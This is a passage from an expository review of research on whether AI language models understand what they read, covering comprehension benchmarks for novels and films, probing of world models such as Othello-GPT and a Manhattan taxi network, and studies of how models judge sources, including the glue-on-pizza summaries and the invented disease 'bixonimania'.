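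Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped to create the challenge, now accept that beating it did not show common sense. They had believed that a system able to reason about trophies, potatoes and ungrateful students would know much else and have some way of learning more. Other researchers had doubted the challenge before any system beat it, which sets this case apart from the habit that the San Diego academics complained of, where critics meet each success by asking for something harder. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. That April another researcher, Ed Hovy, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably crack it.

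The challenge was also a small test. Researchers usually report scores on 273 sentences, so even a perfect score would have fallen short of the 299 correct answers needed to show an error rate below 1 per cent. A score of 90.1 per cent means 27 mistakes. Davis wrote most of the sentences himself in the summer of 2010, at about three pairs an hour, choosing ones that sounded natural. They therefore reflect what one person could think of and are far from a random sample of the common sense that readers need. In 2013 several researchers proposed that programs should also explain their choices, which would have made the test harder to beat by tricks but much harder to mark.

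### Whole novels

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, tested comprehension of whole books rather than single sentences. They asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false. The resulting test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that models would not have been trained on them. A model receives the full text and one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing.

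One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns a character called Nusis, who cannot work out what sort of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that she can. To reject it, a reader must understand that the "key" is the cure for a poison. The annotators estimate that nearly half the pairs need this sort of reasoning over the whole book, and that only about one in eight depends on a sentence or two.

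New readers of six of the books judged 152 of the claims and agreed with the answer key on 148 of them, or 97.4 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, people would judge both claims in a pair correctly about 95 per cent of the time. The best model of 2024, GPT-4o, did so for 55.8 per cent of pairs, and models' explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right.

Those scores are now out of date. In August 2025, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that newer models had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public part consists of classic novels, which the models had probably been trained on, along with much commentary. Yu and colleagues therefore built a test that is harder to pass from memory. They had language models write backstories for characters in 13 books, and people who knew the books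 well judged whether each of the 795 backstories fitted the book. In one, Abbé Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* joins the Jesuits and secretly studies Indian medicine in Goa. The annotators ruled this out, partly because Faria never shows any knowledge of medicine in the novel.

People scored an F1 of 81.7 on a subset of these items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 on the full set. F1 has a maximum of 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. When Yu and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind the answers, the gap grew to more than 30 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the annotators could look things up, while Gemini got its 65.1 from its memory of the book. Gemini did slightly worse when software supplied forty excerpts. Some of the verdicts are also debatable, since a man may have studied something he never mentions again.

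Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension of the text more directly in *SagaScale*, with 1,124 questions on 103 novels. They removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, which helped reduce the set from an original 11,584. Most of the models tested, which dated from 2024 and 2025, struggled with long texts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro handled them well. Models whose context window could hold the whole novel did better when they read all of it than when they searched it for useful passages.

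Results from July 2026 suggest that the main remaining difficulty is finding the right passage. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions about long works of fiction correctly when the researchers gave it the chapter containing the answer. When software had to find the evidence, the model's accuracy ranged from 18 to 90 per cent, depending on the software. Claude had also helped to decide which answers counted as correct, so the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 175 right. Statistically, 176 right answers out of 176 suggest an error rate below about 1.7 per cent on such questions. This is good evidence that the best models understand a chapter, at least well enough to answer short factual questions about it. It is weaker evidence of how well they handle clues scattered through a whole book, which NoCha was designed to test.

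### Films

Films are harder for current systems. Following a new film or novel is also one of the tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. For *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) watched 61 popular sound films whose copyright had probably lapsed and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about them. One question is about the order in which four characters are arrested, and another is about whether one of the characters or the audience first sees a doctor come into a room.

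Bamman and colleagues then gave three leading language models only the title and year of each film. People have written so much about these films that the models answered about 40 per cent of the questions correctly, when guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers removed questions until the score from the title alone fell to about the level of guessing, which left 628 questions. On an earlier film test, where guessing would score 50 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 66.3 per cent without seeing anything.

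The best system got 61.1 per cent of these right, and many models that worked only from pictures did little better than chance. People scored 82.0 per cent on a sample from ten of the films. The real gap may be somewhat smaller than 21 points, because people were tested on the original set, before Bamman and colleagues removed questions that were probably easier than average. Even so, a system that misses nearly four questions in ten is not following a film as a viewer does. The result fits with the Cambrian-S model's trouble keeping count across hours of video.

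Some of these questions test visual perception more than comprehension. Video systems usually process only a selection of frames, so a model that misses a doctor in a doorway may never have received the frames that show the doctor. This distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether a machine can follow a film, but it matters for the claim that the machine doesn't understand stories. The results on written chapters make that claim hard to defend.

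### Potemkin understanding

The tests so far count wrong answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that right answers can mislead too. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like prosperous settlements.

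They argue that an exam can test understanding while covering only a tiny part of a subject because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. Let *F*ₕ be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, including the correct way. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that nobody using an interpretation in *F*ₕ gets entirely right unless that interpretation is correct. If the set of ways in which models interpret the concept, *F*ₗ, contains misunderstandings that no person would have, a model can pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong.

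Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models had to define each concept, say whether an example fitted it, produce an example under some constraint, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The "potemkin rate", which measures failure to use a concept after defining it correctly, was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

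The figure of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, which gets half the examples wrong. The models therefore misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, which is still a lot given that they had just stated the definition.

A further test measured how consistent models were with their own output. Each model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged which it was without being told where it came from. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The two most consistent models, o3-mini at 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.04, were both trained in step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the incoherence could be fixed. But o3-mini's consistency did not carry over to another task, where it did no better than average at writing related questions on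 a topic, answering them and marking its own answers.

### Which failures have lasted

The Potemkin study tested only models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the models of 2026. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, examines how far such papers lag behind the best systems. By May 2026 researchers could use models that reason at length and call other software, neither of which was possible when many published tests were designed. Only a rerun, not the audit, could show whether the old failures would disappear on newer models.

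The models that proved open conjectures in Lean must have applied a great many mathematical definitions correctly, so the claim that language models in general can define concepts but not use them is no longer tenable. It is still an open question whether models now recognise a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy as reliably as they define it.

Most of the failures that newer models have overcome involve text that contains everything relevant, such as a sentence with a pronoun or a single chapter. The film test is the best evidence of a remaining failure. It is unclear how the newest models would do with clues scattered across a whole novel, because the published scores are too old.

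### The objection that people fail too

People got nearly a fifth of the film questions wrong, and did no better on the invented lives. Bamman and colleagues traced some of these errors to the questions themselves, since a few had more than one defensible answer and others depended on a scene that was easy to miss. A machine that scored 82 per cent on films would have matched the people tested, so it makes no sense to require 100 per cent before accepting that a machine understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow a few ridiculous answers, since everyone has lapses. People also credit one another with understanding on far less evidence than a test of 10,000 questions, which no school could set.

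Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the pattern of mistakes matters more than their number. A teacher can tell from a pupil's haikus what the pupil has misunderstood and correct it. If a model's mistakes follow no pattern that a person would recognise, a user cannot predict from its good answers where it will fail.

This is a good reason to examine mistakes closely, but the study did not establish that people would behave differently. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the same tasks to people. Teachers have complained for generations about students who can recite a definition but not use it. Benjamin Bloom and colleagues, in a 1956 work on education quoted by Leyton-Brown and Shoham, warned that a schoolchild doing something correctly is not, by itself, evidence of understanding. Mancoridis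 and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct uses as well as a definition, but it made only a modest difference for the models.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on rough shortcuts, often several at once. But they think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut failing, override it, and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. To compare the two fairly, researchers would therefore need to give people and models the same definitions and examples, tell both when they had gone wrong, and see which stopped making that kind of mistake.

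## Do AI systems build a model of what their data describe?

Comprehension tests measure only a system's answers, and a system can answer correctly by using either a representation of the subject or patterns in the wording. The four views differ first on which of these a trained network contains. Researchers can investigate by examining the network's internal activity while it works. The clearest experiments use small networks trained on a single subject, such as a board game or a street map, because researchers then know exactly what an accurate representation must include.

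### Probing a network and editing its activity

As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers. To test whether a network tracks the state of a game board, for example, researchers run it on many games, record its activations after each move, and label each record with the actual board position. They train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the board correctly on those, the activations must contain the information in some form.

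A successful probe can mislead, because the activations might record only the moves so far, and a flexible enough probe could work out the board from those moves by itself. Researchers guard against this by running the same probe on an untrained network. They also prefer linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

The information might also be present without affecting what the network does. To check, researchers alter the activations until the probe's reading changes, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes to match.

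### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. They did not tell the network the rules, that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4. In new games, its first choice of next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because there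 are far too many possible games. A version trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one particular opening move still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

A non-linear probe misread only 1.7 per cent of the squares from the trained network's activations, compared with 26 per cent from an untrained network's. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that the probe reported one disc as the other colour. This changed which moves should be legal, so they compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have been repeating what it had seen in such positions.

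Beckmann and Queloz compare the discovery to hearing a bird call out legal moves for your game, then finding that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. The editing experiment is like moving one of the seeds and hearing the bird call out different moves.

Linear probes had misread more than 20 per cent of the squares, so the non-linear probe might have computed the board itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed that doubt. Li and colleagues had used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues instead tested whether a square's disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

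The change matters because black is the player to move on one turn and the opponent on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the owner of the disc with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The network had represented the board in a simple form all along, but from the point of view of the player to move. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors on average.

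Later work found more structure in the representation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes it as combining separate codes for squares and colours. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move broke.

But the network does not always use its representation of the board to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates that representation first and then works out the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and did so more often as the game went on. They suspected a shortcut,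 since most of the empty squares late in the game are likely to be legal moves. The network also becomes less reliable towards the end of the game. Li and colleagues had counted only its first choice of move, but when Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gave to every illegal move, the total rose to about 7 per cent near the end.

Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a network can learn to represent what sequences describe by learning to predict them, and that it uses this representation. This refutes the claim that such networks can hold only patterns in the wording. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also takes the Othello work as support for the idea that language models can represent complex environments in general. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from one game, because Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a list of moves contains everything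 needed to reconstruct the board. Hardly any ordinary text describes its subject that completely.

The result also leaves the question of grounding open. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the game, but people supplied the convention that matches each token to a square, which is part of what connects this model to Othello. The network learned how the squares relate to one another, much as Piantadosi and Hill would expect, but could not have identified C4 on a real board.

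### A street map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests are too easy to pass. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, still makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because columns rarely fill up. Checking whether a program's next move is legal therefore reveals very little about whether it represents the board.

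Their stricter standard considers everything that could follow. Suppose a taxi is at some corner with some destination, and call this situation *q*. Let *s* be any series of turns that leads to *q*. A network has recovered the street map if

*L*ₘ(*s*) = *L*(*q*) for every *q* and every *s* that leads to it

where *L*(*q*) is the set of onward routes that the real streets allow, and *L*ₘ(*s*) is the set to which the network gives more than a negligible probability. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the network should therefore allow them the same onward routes.

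Vafa and colleagues tested this with records of real taxi trips. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street and turned each trip into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. On new trips, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations 91 per cent of the time. But the network scored 0.10, where 1 is perfect, on a test of whether it treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. A network trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50 on the same test.

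They also drew the map implied by each network's directions, using a method that kept to the real streets wherever it could. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

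The faults mattered once the taxi had to leave its planned route. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns, making sure that the destination could still be reached. With a 1 per cent chance of this at each turn, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes had about 38 turns on average, so the chance of getting through a typical trip without a detour was roughly

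0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

About 32 per cent of trips would then have had a detour, and about 31 per cent failed. The estimate is rough because routes vary in length, but it suggests that almost any detour made the network fail. The network trained on random routes did far better, completing 74 per cent of its trips when 75 per cent of its turns were replaced. A likely reason is that shortest routes contain no examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

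The same tests gave very different results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well, and it continued to play well when Vafa and colleagues introduced random legal moves. The other, which Li and colleagues had trained on only about 140,000 championship games, treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if they led to different ones, and its play broke down as soon as it faced random moves. So two networks of the same design, trained on the same game, can differ greatly in how well they represent it.

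Longer training helps networks handle detours. Vafa and colleagues had trained on the random taxi routes for one pass through the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used six passes, and an ordinary network then completed 85 per cent of trips when detours replaced 75 per cent of its turns. That is 11 points higher than Vafa and colleagues' result, though the difference may not be exact because the two teams tested different trips.

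Teoh and colleagues think that ordinary training does little to make a network form a compact record of its position, because attention gives it access to every earlier turn. They therefore also trained a network to predict its own next internal state, an approach related to JEPA. This raised the detour score to 95 per cent and left only scattered, mostly local errors in the implied map. Training a network to predict several turns ahead also raised the score to 95 per cent, so the improvement does not require predicting internal states.

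### Planets without gravity

A follow-up asked whether a network would learn a scientific law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns. The network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. Newton's law also applies to problems unrelated to planets' future positions.

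They then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on examples of the force acting on each planet. A learner that already had Newton's law should need few examples. The network predicted the forces badly, and when the researchers used software to find formulas that fitted its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. The task was possible, because a comparison model given the true masses, speeds and positions recovered the right law every time.

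Vafa and colleagues' explanation is that training a network to predict rewards it only for distinctions that affect what comes next. They fine-tuned a network trained on Othello to draw the whole board. The boards it drew often contained mistakes, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This fits other researchers' findings that networks trained on Othello or arithmetic use "bags of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb.

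Two replies appeared in February 2026. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning had damaged the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and applied a linear probe to it. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, where 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning, the network's own answers had a correlation of 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had stars of the same mass, and training on them had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

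Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted badly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the target energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation with that energy to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to predict it during fine-tuning.

This is a serious objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the network had learned the law of gravity. The probe's estimates were still off by about a quarter on average, and the formula fitted to them contained 1/*r*² along with an extra term that is not in Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they tested whether the network would apply what it had learned to a new task, and it did not, even if it contained the ingredients of the law.

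Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted that the network had failed and looked for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training nothing in the tokens showed which positions were close together. Even after training, the network represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds, which was too inaccurate for it to work out the distances between objects.

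Liu and colleagues supplied the positions as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For short time steps Δ*t*, the next position **r** follows from the last two:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term, in which **a** is the acceleration due to gravity, bends the path towards the sun. A network that can use only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this term, and linear probes recovered the force from the network almost perfectly. With a hundred positions, the network represented the force less well, but probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

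The network with the longer history learned Kepler's account instead of Newton's, and it made better predictions. A network can therefore model the orbit without learning the law of gravity, since the ellipse is a real feature of the planet's motion and fitting it is a sensible way to predict. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network of this kind would fail in situations unlike its training data, where Newton's law would still hold. Their own network learned Newton's account only after they limited its history with his equations in mind, so this result is weak evidence that ordinary training would find the law.

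### Inside large language models

Researchers can list everything a model trained on a game should represent, but they can't do this for a large language model, so they look for particular representations while it answers particular questions. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of its commercial models. The researchers approximated the network with one that was easier to interpret, because each of its parts tended to respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which parts influenced an answer, then tested their explanation by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

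When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas, which the question doesn't mention, and then answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

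The study also found concepts shared across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model used many of the same internal parts to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite, then used other parts to produce the answer in the right language. Anthropic compared two models and found that the larger one shared more of its parts between languages. We would expect this sharing if the model represents meanings as well as wordings, and it is hard to explain as a separate set of word patterns for each language.

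In another case, the model had to write a second line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". Before starting the line, it activated a representation of "rabbit". When researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes such a model as representing a goal in advance and using it to shape the words leading up to it. A network trained to predict one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens away.

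These examples are convincing because editing the activity changed the answers, but researchers chose them partly because the method worked on them. Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In their 2026 review, Keller and Eisenmann conclude that language models contain circuits that support multi-step reasoning, but that researchers are still far from explaining all of the models' behaviour.

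The large language models in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study showed some of the same inconsistency as the taxi networks. Their task was to seat three people in a row from clues. "B is two seats away from C" puts A in the middle, so it allows the same arrangements as "A is in seat 2". A model that keeps track of the arrangements should accept the same further statements after either clue. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its score may be a poor guide to the models of 2026.

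It is unclear how far results from small networks apply to large ones. The taxi and orbit networks each learned from one kind of sequence, and nothing else in their training rewarded a better map or a law of gravity. A large model is trained on street directions, maps, complaints about roadworks and physics textbooks, so an accurate representation could improve many different predictions. But it also has far more subjects to represent. It may well have an accurate model of chess openings but only a collection of half-correct rules about a small town's streets, so success on one subject is weak evidence of success on another.

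### Results that would count against each view

Marcus and Davis argued that deep learning could not build cognitive models of a situation, and Othello-GPT is a small counterexample. A much stronger one would come from an ordinary language model reading a new story like that of Almanzo and the wallet. Researchers would have to find the model's representation of the wallet's location, edit the activations to move the wallet back into Mr Thompson's pocket, and see consistent changes in every later answer that depended on where the wallet was. If such representations remained patchy as networks grew and trained on more data, that would support the view that an idea is missing.

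LeCun's claim that text is not enough would be hard to defend if a network trained only on text represented how a shirt folds as accurately as one trained on video. If the representation stayed poor until the network received video or handled real objects, that would be good evidence for his claim. No result of this kind could count against Searle, who could accept everything researchers found inside a network and still deny that it understood.

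The strongest evidence against the view that prediction produces understanding would be networks that kept getting better at prediction without becoming more consistent about the things they predicted. The taxi network trained on shortest routes comes closest, since it gave nearly perfect directions but had a very poor map. But Teoh and colleagues used the random routes for their longer training, so their result doesn't show whether the shortest-route network would also improve. Training that network for much longer and then adding detours would test this fairly directly and take little compute.

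It is harder to say what would count against the view that understanding comes in degrees, because a mixture of successes and failures is consistent with it. The view does imply that different tests can give different results for the same network. If probes, edits, detours and new tasks nearly always gave the same result, a plain yes or no would be enough. So far the results have often differed. For example, the shortest-route taxi network did well when researchers probed it for the taxi's location, but badly when they closed a single street.

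## Can AI systems judge the source, date and truth of what they read?

To decide how far to believe a text, a reader needs to know where it came from and whether the texts that agree with it came from the same source.

Suppose she thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, which means odds of 1 to 9. She then reads a report from a source that is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. The report triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If other sources of the same quality found out for themselves, each of their reports triples the odds again. After *k* independent reports,

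odds = (1/9) × 3ᵏ

Ten independent reports bring the odds to 6,561 to 1. But if nine of the ten are copies of the first, she has really heard from one source, and the odds should stay at 3 to 9. With ten reports in front of her, the right probability depends on how many of them are independent:

| Independent sources behind the ten reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
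| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

A reader who can't tell copies from independent reports may take ten copies for ten separate sources. She will then expect to be wrong in about one in 6,500 such cases, but she will actually be wrong in three out of four.

Real cases are harder to judge. A newspaper may have checked an agency story before reprinting it, so its copy adds some evidence. Two reporters who have never read each other's work may have relied on the same press release. A joke should leave the odds that a claim is true roughly unchanged, because people joke about both true and false things.

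### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining does not directly train a network to judge the source, date or truth of what it reads. Most documents arrive without a source or a date, and the network has to predict the false ones as well as the true ones. If a claim appears in ten copies, training adjusts the weights ten times towards the same words. This helps the network predict text, since a widely copied claim will probably turn up again, but it is the wrong way to work out whether the claim is true. Developers usually remove exact and near-exact copies before training, but this can miss ten news articles that each reword the same press release.

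Distinguishing between sources can indirectly improve a network's predictions, because some sources help to predict others. A Wikipedia article is likely to be more useful for predicting a wide range of other text than a post on the message board 4chan. A network that relied more on what it learned from the more useful sources would make better predictions overall.

### Learning which source to trust

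Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can have this effect. They used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whom they renamed with random strings. Cleopatra, for example, might become "xyz". They then trained the model in two stages:

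1. The model saw questions and answers about the renamed people, such as what xyz did for a living (she was a queen). In separate documents, it saw definitions that linked each string to a real name. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
2. The model saw definitions of new strings for other people, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

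When the researchers asked about the new strings, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. All the second-stage definitions with these two tags were correct, so only the tags could explain the difference. The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well. So it had learned to predict some statements without relying on them much when answering questions, roughly as a person should treat a satirical article.

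The effect was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. In most tests, it appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition, a detail that shouldn't matter. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that was new to it, which the researchers could not explain.

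In another version, the tags were right only part of the time. The model ignored a tag that was no better than chance, but when a tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more fully than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

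Krasheninnikov and colleagues then used probes to check whether the model, while answering a question about a string, still had any record of which tag had come with the definition. With definitions in the usual order, the probes found none. The model seems to have taken the source into account during training and then lost track of it. Someone who learns that a newspaper invented its stories can go back and doubt whatever she read there, but this model probably couldn't. (The probes did succeed when the string came before the tag, so the loss isn't inevitable.)

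In this experiment, "reliable" means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a common misunderstanding or a popular conspiracy theory could therefore make the sources that repeat it look trustworthy. Ten websites that copy a false claim from one another would each seem reliable because the other nine agree. The network would again be treating copies as independent evidence, and the mistake would now affect its judgement of the sources as well as of the claim. The experiment used only toy data, and it is still unclear how strong the effect is on the text that developers actually use.

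Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labels can help a network pick out the data worth learning from. They trained networks on artificial data that was seven-eighths junk. When the junk looked like random facts, the networks stored much less of the useful knowledge unless they trained for far longer. Adding one special token to every useful document recovered much of the loss. With the token, a network that saw each useful fact 300 times stored as much per parameter as one trained without junk that saw each fact 100 times. The token is similar to a web page's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, and they suggest adding domain names to all pretraining data because a network can learn without being told which domains are rich in knowledge.

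This is good evidence that networks can learn to favour a source, but not that they favour it because it is accurate. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, the usefulness of data in that experiment depended on how often it returned to the same subject, not on whether other data supported it. A propaganda site that repeated the same few claims every day might count as very useful by this standard.

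Gao and colleagues labelled real pretraining data with web domains. After training, they could improve their models' performance further and reduce harmful output by putting a suitable web address in front of the prompt. The models had evidently learned what kind of text goes with what kind of address. But they did not study how the labels interact with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

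### Jokes, satire and an invented disease

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of bad ones. One summary recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, advice from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another advised eating at least one small rock a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

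Google explained the second case by saying that hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, and that a geology software company had reprinted the satire on its website. Readers of *The Onion* know from the masthead that the article is a joke, but on the geology company's site it could pass for expert advice. Google then limited the use of satire and user posts in its summaries. That probably prevented many errors, but such a filter doesn't make a model any better at recognising a joke.

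Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, invented an eye disease called "bixonimania" and put papers about it online to test AI. In 2025, several popular chatbots might have told people with sore, itchy eyes from looking at screens that they had it, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

The papers contained clues that any attentive reader would have caught, some of which Mind Matters lists. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy, and the funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The disease's name ended in "-mania", a psychiatric suffix that no real eye disease would have. One passage stated that "this entire paper is made up". The chatbots were fooled anyway, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew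 It Was Fake* stresses how obvious the falsehood was.

The chatbots were probably responding to the style. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (Walker, 2026) quotes a researcher named Omar, who said that models make more things up when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. Medical style is normally decent evidence that a text is sincere, but it should count for nothing when the text itself states that it is fiction.

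Three researchers in India failed the test too. They cited the fake papers as real ones in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article. Until then, anyone searching for the disease could find what looked like separate support for it, although the article only repeated the fake papers' claims.

The published accounts cover the chatbots of 2025. Asking a 2026 model about bixonimania would prove little, because so many journalists have written about the hoax that the model could give the right answer from memory. A fair test of newer models would need another invented disease that nobody has exposed as fake.

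Models can also mistake text in a document for an instruction that they should follow.

### Answers about the news

The broadest evidence on everyday use comes from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which built on an earlier BBC study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages and judged more than 3,000 answers.

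The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent. An assistant might, for example, credit a broadcaster with a false claim it never made. Some answers also presented satire or opinion as fact, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. This was still happening a year after Google's AI Overviews recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

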